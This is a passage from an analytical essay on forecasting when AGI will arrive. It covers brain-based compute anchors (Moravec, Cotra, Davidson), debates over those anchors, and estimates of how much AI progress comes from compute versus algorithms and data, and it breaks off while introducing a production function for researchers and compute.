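A forecaster who counts trials doesn't need to estimate how much compute AGI requires. With such an estimate, the forecaster could use compute to measure how far the largest training runs fall short and how fast the gap is closing. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP is four orders of magnitude below a requirement of 10^30. If the largest runs grew tenfold a year, they would reach it in four years.

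The hard part is estimating the requirement. Most attempts start from the human brain, the one system we know to have general intelligence.

### From the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counts about a million nerve fibres leaving the retina. Each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

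100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings Moravec to 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

In an earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had used 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had already moved the date to 2040 by 1999, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

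More recently, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy gave a median estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for matching the brain at cognitive tasks. One H100 chip has almost exactly that peak speed, and the world now has the equivalent of around 20 million of them. AGI still doesn't exist, so brain-like speed is not enough. A computer also needs the right program, and training a program takes far more computation than running it for a moment.

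### A lifetime and the whole of evolution

Later forecasters therefore asked how much computation it took to produce a capable brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while a person grows up and learns. Davidson calls this lifetime compute. Ten thousand H100s running at 28% of their peak speed would perform that much computation in about four days.

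But a newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors, back to the first neurons, performed about 10^41 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's guide to the estimate, it assumes that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over a billion years, 10^41 FLOP works out to about 3,000 FLOP per second per animal.

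Nobody can closely check the estimate that evolution took 10^41 computations, and one later account gives 10^45. Even the lower figure is 17 orders of magnitude more than the computation in a human lifetime. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, it would take 26 years to grow by that much.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, combined these two estimates with four others to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford that much.

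| Anchor | Assumption about the model | Typical FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It learns roughly as efficiently as a child | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | It runs at brain speed and learns from quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | It has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | It runs at brain speed and learns from slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
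| Neural network, long horizon | It runs at brain speed and learns from very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime figure here is 10,000 times Davidson's, partly because Cotra raised the estimate to reflect that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a good chance that a model with the compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would be transformative, and AlphaStar wasn't. However, Epoch AI puts the figure at about 10^27 even before these adjustments, without explaining why it is so far above 10^24.

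Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. They assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain and has the usual number of parameters for a neural network of that size. The amount of training then depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. This is very short for predicting the next word, but may be a year for running a business. Cotra used horizons from one second to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) and considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

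For the second question, what developers could afford, Cotra made three assumptions:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- From 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

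The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Davidson's use of the same numbers

Davidson used the biological figures to set the chance of success for the compute trials described in the previous section. In one version, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest training run reaches lifetime compute, and trials start in 1956. In another, the chance reaches 50% at evolution's 10^41 FLOP, and trials start at 10^21 FLOP, which is what a brain performs in two weeks. Davidson reasoned that developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to find its faults.

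| Largest training run by 2036 | Lifetime | Evolution | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8.9% | 13% | 15% |
| $100 billion | 16% | 22% | 29% |

The evolution version gives a higher probability of AGI by 2036 than the lifetime version, even though it requires 10^17 times as much compute. The lifetime version gave AGI almost a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, so the fact that it didn't arrive greatly lowers the estimated chance of success in later trials. The evolution version starts so late that it includes hardly any failed trials.

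The last column drops the trial formula. It assumes that AGI almost certainly needs more than 10^21 FLOP and probably less than 10^41, and spreads the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude in between. Davidson reserves 20% for requirements above 10^41, which leaves 4% for each order. By his count, training runs had eliminated 2.7 orders by 2020, and the $100 million case adds about 3.3 more by 2036. The chance of AGI in that period is therefore

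(3.3 × 4%) / (100% − 2.7 × 4%) = 15%

Unlike the trial formula, an even spread raises the chance of success at the next order of magnitude after each failure, because fewer possibilities remain. That chance starts at 4% and rises to 6.7% after ten failures and 17% after nineteen. Davidson recommends the even spread only to people who are fairly confident that evolution's total compute would be enough.

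This choice matters more by the end of 2026. If the record for training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year since GPT-3, it stands at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and training runs have ruled out 6.4 of the 20 orders of magnitude. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 compares with the trial-based forecast in the previous section as follows.

| Growth in the largest run after 2026 | Trials counted from 1956 | Even spread |
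|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year | 4% | 11% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5% | 21% |
| 4.5-fold a year | 12% | 35% |

The same growth in compute since 2020 thus lowers one forecast for each further doubling and raises the other. Part of the gap comes from the later starting point, but much of it comes from the belief that some amount of compute below 10^41 would be enough.

### Training runs have passed the lifetime figure

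GPT-3 used about a third of Davidson's estimate of lifetime compute. Google's language model PaLM passed the estimate in 2022, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the larger Olmo 3 model matched the estimate almost exactly.

We estimate that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 to 500 lifetimes. The estimate combines Epoch AI's ranges for chips and training time with a utilisation of 15% to 35%. The leading companies don't disclose enough to repeat the calculation for 2026, but the projected record of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would be 2,500 lifetimes.

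These runs show that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the methods developers have used so far, but it might be enough with other methods. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, every adult has learned with roughly that much computation, although they started with a brain that evolution had already shaped.

The absence of AGI is also only weak evidence against Davidson's lifetime version. The starting point in 1956 was about 18 orders of magnitude below 10^24 FLOP, and training runs have since gone only about three and a half orders of magnitude above it. His formula gives a 50% chance of AGI by 10^24 FLOP and only 54% by 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

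Cotra's figures describe what a developer would need with 2020 methods, so a comparison with them has to allow for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency has risen about 700-fold, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for 2019 to 2026, the projected record is equivalent to nearly 2 × 10^30 FLOP. That is well above Cotra's lifetime anchor, but the short-horizon anchor is still more than 50 times higher. Ruling out the lifetime anchor changes Cotra's forecast little, because that anchor had only 5% of the weight.

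### Do brains tell us anything about programs?

Yudkowsky objects that comparing the computation of brains and computers is irrelevant to predicting AGI. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, and Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. The energy comparison sounds absurd only because we know more about how each uses energy than about how each uses computation.

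Yudkowsky thinks the compute needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it. As their knowledge grows, the requirement falls, but nobody can plot either the knowledge or the requirement. Forecasters extend the trend in hardware because they can measure it.

Yudkowsky also tests Cotra's assumption about algorithms against history. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, a developer using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times its compute. Yudkowsky finds this impossible to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers.

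Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as its useful power consumption rose, if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power level, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions.

This is a reasonable argument for measuring progress by compute, but a weaker argument for treating the brain's compute as a target, because performance can rise steadily with compute without AGI arriving at any particular multiple of what a brain uses.

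Karnofsky's stronger argument is that the anchors give a rough upper limit, because once a developer can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will probably do so or find a cheaper way. Cotra makes the same point in her report. An unforeseen method would therefore make the forecast too late, but not useless. Karnofsky notes that even the evolution anchor implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

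The upper limit holds only if the brute-force method would work at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at about the ability one might expect of a GPT-4. Models have since far surpassed GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky's view, but developers have also added methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning, so this progress doesn't test the original design alone.

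One commenter on Karnofsky's reply was more worried about data. GPT-3 could learn from existing text, but there may be no similar supply of data for the skills AGI needs. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could, for a tenth of that, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce the data. The first commenter doubted that money would solve the problem, because data that teaches the hardest skills is hard to create. Cotra had allowed for shortages of this kind and warned that the forecast was probably too high for years as close as 2025.

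### Why Cotra's date now looks late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra's main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. It relies on a review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they had expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, and it tripled each year.

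Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 20 years, and if it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 11. Counting from 2020, AGI would arrive around 2040 at the slower rate or around 2031 at the faster one. Changing the requirement matters less than changing the growth rate, since a requirement ten times larger adds only about one year at the faster rate.

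Cotra based the assumption about algorithms mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, then made it more cautious. Cotra acknowledged that this component had received the least research. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that the model also used single values for such quantities instead of ranges, which made the final forecast look too certain.

The faster growth also supports part of Yudkowsky's case, since he had argued that better knowledge would reduce the compute required in ways a smooth trend would not reflect. But the progress came within deep learning, and Astral Codex Ten finds no change in method large enough to make effective compute meaningless.

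The retrospective is less convincing when it argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizon because models can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR's time horizon measures the length of a task, while Cotra's measures how long it takes to get useful feedback during training. A model trained on quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks.

These reviews show that Cotra's assumptions about inputs were too low, but they can't establish whether her compute requirements were right, because AGI has not arrived.

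### Models that came after

In 2023, Davidson published a model that kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement but allowed AI to speed up its own development. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much additional effective compute developers need to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Automation adds to the research effort. The model uses an equation similar to the Jones equation to calculate how much that effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms raise effective compute further. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, uses the same method.

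With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI around 2040, or 2043 in Astral Codex Ten's account. The AI Futures Project says that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Crox's update gives 2030, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

The AI Futures Project's own model, released in December 2025, extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and calculates how much effective compute developers would need to get there. This method replaces estimates based on the brain, and the group considers it better evidence than biology. But it still requires a guess about what time horizon would be long enough, and it makes the compute requirement depend on measurements of what AI can do.

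One revision moved the date later. The group's previous model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the new one gives 2032, mainly because it projects less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

The new forecast is also sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable numbers in the AI Futures Model. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it alone could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

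## How much of past AI progress do the inputs explain?

Cotra and Davidson badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. To avoid repeating that mistake, a forecaster needs to know how much of AI's past progress came from more computation and how much from better algorithms. Researchers agree that both mattered, but their estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

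### The case for compute

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves overtook programs modelled on how grandmasters think, and Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay gives examples but no measurements. Because search and learning are themselves algorithms, we can't work out from the examples what share of the progress came from faster chips.

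Scaling laws are more precise because they are formulas, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such formulas for language models in 2020, and two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments (A is not the level of technology from the Jones equation). E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data.

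Hoffmann and colleagues estimated both exponents at around 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, making a model ten times as large halves the second term, and training it on ten times as much text halves the third. Doing both takes 100 times the compute. For their model, Chinchilla, E is 1.69 and the other two terms add up to 0.25, so the loss is 1.94. With 100 times the compute, the loss would be 1.81, which means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14% to 16%.

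The formula covers only text prediction, and by that measure the return looks poor. But a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do, and measuring that gain requires other tests.

The scaling results that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 are now mostly of historical interest. They had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, and trained Chinchilla on twenty tokens per parameter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that later researchers traced the error in the 2020 advice partly to the small models Kaplan's team had tested.

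Developers have since moved away from Hoffmann's ratio too. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that developers now overtrain frontier models by up to a factor of 100 relative to it. A smaller model trained for longer takes more compute to train than a compute-optimal model of the same performance, but less to run.

### Counting better algorithms as extra compute

A scaling law applies to one method of training a model. When researchers find a better method, developers can reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters account for this gain using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

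Suppose reaching a certain test score took 3 × 10^25 FLOP last year and takes 10^25 FLOP this year. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled, so a run of 10^25 FLOP now has as much effective compute as a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP had last year. If the developer also uses 4.5 times as much training compute, effective compute has grown 13.5-fold.

Researchers could measure efficiency directly by training new models with old methods, but this is expensive, so most work from records of existing models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post by Anson Ho, describes two approaches. Researchers can pick a level of ability and track the least compute any model needed to reach it, or they can fit a statistical model to a large collection of results.

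Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took a mainly statistical approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They extended Hoffmann's formula by assuming that each parameter and each token becomes more useful by a constant percentage every year. They then compared about 90 versions of the extended formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

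"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a nearly threefold improvement each year. An extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore doubled about 34 times, 20 from training compute and 14 from algorithms.

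The team also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in performance among the factors. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which the factors could be introduced. Larger models and datasets accounted for about 81% of the improvement between a simple 2012 network and GPT-3, and about 93% of the improvement between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. (The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind almost all current language models.) Across all the comparisons, the team attributes 60% to 95% of the gains to scaling and the remaining 5% to 40% to algorithms.

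These results support Sutton's view, but the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result. In Epoch AI's post, Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

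### Why later estimates are higher

Most later estimates are above threefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) get 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and Ho's current best guess is tenfold. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Source | Improvement per year | What it covers |
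|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Small models and their training data, 2019 to 2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Pre-training at large scale, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) | Time horizons |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Scores on many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Best guess for all stages of training |
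| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Cheapest models at each level of ability, 2023 to 2025 |

Ho and colleagues deliberately left out everything after pre-training, the source of much recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

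The answer also depends on the period measured. Whitfill and colleagues find that, among models trained in the same way, those with ten times the compute have time horizons about 2.8 times as long. On METR's trend since 2019, the horizon grew 3.6-fold a year, which would require effective compute to grow about 17-fold a year. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold, leaving a factor of 3.7 for algorithms, close to the published estimate of 3.5. But with the horizon's recent growth of tenfold a year, the same calculation gives an efficiency gain of 35-fold. Either algorithms have been improving much faster, or new training methods have changed how the horizon responds to compute.

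MIRI's figures measure how fast other developers can catch up with an existing level of ability. They can learn from the leader's work, or even distil the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known ability, but the leader can't learn from it how to build something better.

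Tracking the model that uses the least training compute to reach a given level of performance also gives noisy results when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would rise about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year.

### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold improvement each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues that developers gained more from cleaning, selecting and generating text than from better algorithms, though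 Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of seven training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Using both improved it only about 15-fold, compared with 44-fold if the two gains had multiplied, so the two kinds of improvement partly substitute for each other.

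The result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that large models have enough capacity to learn even from mediocre text, so careful data selection may help them less. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was making large training runs possible, since older methods tend to become unstable or run out of memory at that size. If so, part of the progress we attribute to compute depended on algorithms, because without them developers couldn't have used the extra chips.

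### Separating compute from algorithms with the ECI

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. The ECI makes it possible to ask the same question about harder tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model's expected score on the benchmark is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should solve about 25% of it and a model with an ECI of 150 about 72%.

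Epoch AI estimates all these values together from a large table of benchmark results. Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, but if models X and Y share one benchmark, and Y and Z share another, Epoch can compare X and Z through Y. The calculation does not use release dates or compute figures, so any link between compute and the ECI comes from the benchmark results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied an early version of this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points on the current ECI scale. To find out how much of this rise came from compute, the researchers looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with the same methods, so differences in their ability should come from compute alone.

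The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters and the smallest has 8 billion. Meta trained both on the same text, so the largest used about 50 times the compute. In Epoch AI's current data, the largest has an ECI of 129 and the smallest has 115, so 50 times the compute raised the ECI by 14 points.

Doubling training compute added about 0.12 units on average across the three families. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it contributed about 0.25 units a year. The other 0.30 units a year came from better algorithms and data, equivalent to a sixfold rise in efficiency each year. Compute would explain a little under half of the progress, a smaller share than Ho and colleagues found for predicting text.

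This split depends heavily on the choice of models. With Llama 2 alone, algorithms and data contribute 0.26 units a year, or about half. With Llama 3.1 alone, they contribute 0.40 units, or almost three quarters. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no good reason to exclude it.

Training compute explains even less of the progress since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. GPT-5 scores 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI used less training compute for it. Some of this gain comes from another input, inference compute, which reasoning models use more of for each answer.

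### Innovations that work better at larger scale

Multiplying training compute by one efficiency figure assumes that an innovation saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training models.

They began with ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made a small modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for three things they did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters on each token) raised the total to about 76-fold. Ho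 and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain, about 290 times as large.

The team then looked for the missing factor at larger scales. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers, which lack the main improvements made since 2017, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. As compute increased, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one stayed about the same, but its advantage over the LSTM grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

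Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations whose benefit does not grow with scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both grows with compute. A 6.5-fold gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate remains. Better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small innovations that nobody tested could explain it.

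If this is right, developers could appear to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps the same Transformer design, in which each token uses only part of the network, and trains it with more compute each year. Its efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. But the design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so using that as the baseline shows no progress.

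The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which old method researchers compare against. Existing studies report progress per year, but the compute used for notable models has also grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this growth may explain most of the measured gains. For someone still training models with 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. If they are right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. It might also keep researchers from discovering innovations that look unimpressive in small experiments.

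The large numbers in this argument depend on a long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. Someone who tuned large LSTMs as carefully as people have tuned Transformers might also find a smaller gap between the two. The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data.

The 700-fold gain since 2019 that Cunningham and colleagues report is also hard to reconcile with it. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and a small one by current standards, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor a larger scale can explain the gain. Better data probably explains some of it. Cunningham and colleagues measure training time, so some of the gain may also come from using chips more fully, which saves time but not FLOP. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the study, Gundlach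 estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that many innovations work better at larger scale, but argues that how much this affects measured progress depends on how companies measure it. Davidson wants to know how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, which requires excluding gains that come from larger training runs.

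In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports that efficiency rose about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should also train a model with 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If matching that model with 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

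The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. Studies that compare today's models with an LSTM from 2012 cover a period in which compute grew far more, so scale can inflate their results much more. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months and that their internal figures are therefore only slightly too high.

This is a good reason not to apply Gundlach and colleagues' correction to every estimate, but it depends on a guess about what companies do and doesn't make the published long-run estimates more reliable. Davidson asks companies to publish both calculations, which would settle the question without extrapolation from tiny models.

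### Inputs that rise together

Compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially, so it is hard to tell from records of past models how much each contributed to progress. Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, since developers usually introduced new algorithms and larger models at the same time.

Suppose that every year a field quadruples its training compute and doubles its staff, and its best model gains 12 points on some index. At least four explanations fit this record perfectly, but they predict different gains for a year in which staff doubles as usual and compute only doubles.

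| Explanation | Gain in each past year | Gain when compute only doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points per doubling of compute | 12 | 6 |
| 12 points per doubling of staff | 12 | 12 |
| 12 points per year, whatever the inputs | 12 | 12 |
| 3 points per doubling of compute and 6 per doubling of staff | 12 | 9 |

To choose between these explanations, researchers need cases in which one input changes and the others don't. Ten more years of the same growth would not help. The Llama families provide such cases for training compute, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han do so for algorithms and data. There is no comparable experiment for the number of researchers, because nobody has run the same laboratory twice with different staffing levels.

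### What would slower growth in compute do?

A slowdown in compute would be an informative test, and Whitfill and colleagues have forecast its effect on METR's time horizon. Their model starts from effective compute:

growth of the horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, and growth is measured in doublings per year. They estimate ε at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which compute varies by a factor of about 10,000. A straight line on logarithmic scales fits the data well, though the horizon levels off slightly for the largest models.

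The model of algorithmic efficiency is a version of the Jones equation with experimental compute in place of researchers. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as experimental compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is also proportional to that shared rate. Halving the shared rate would then double the horizon's doubling time, for example from seven months to fourteen.

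The team applied this to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as the press reported them in 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, and then its growth slows. As a result, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

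The result depends on the assumption that only experimental compute improves algorithms. In the main model, neither human researchers nor AI systems that do research have a separate effect, so progress can't continue on better ideas alone once compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by AI research on software. They defend the assumption as plausible and simple, and also try a version that includes human researchers. In that version, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This version still leaves out AI researchers, and it depends on an uncertain estimate of how well human researchers can substitute for compute.

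The delays could also be longer. If the slight levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further doubling of compute adds less, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts, compared with two years later in the main forecast.

The best models reached a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, before the forecast slowdown could delay that milestone. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute was still growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic that month. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, also before the forecast slowdown.

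The horizon's faster growth since 2024 also weakens the model, which assumes that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. Public estimates show no matching jump in the growth of training compute. Companies may have increased their experimental compute faster than outsiders can see, or newer training methods may have produced more progress from each unit of compute. In the first case, a slowdown in compute could still cause the predicted delays for tasks longer than a month, while in the second, the delays would depend on whether researchers keep finding such methods.

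## Can more researchers make up for less compute or less time?

A company whose compute stops growing can try to compensate by hiring more researchers. A forecaster who counts only researchers would assume that this works, because the count leaves out how many chips each researcher has for experiments. If two laboratories double their staff but only one also doubles its chips, the researcher count doubles at both, even though the other laboratory now has half as many chips per researcher.

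This error was easy to miss in the past because staff and compute grew together, so either could serve as a measure of both. It becomes serious when they grow at very different rates. AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster than anyone can build data centres.

### A formula for substitution

A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For researchers and compute, economists mostly use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

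F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research and L is researchers' labour, all measured relative to their starting levels. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. F replaces the number of researchers in the Jones equation, so doubling F doubles the pace of progress.

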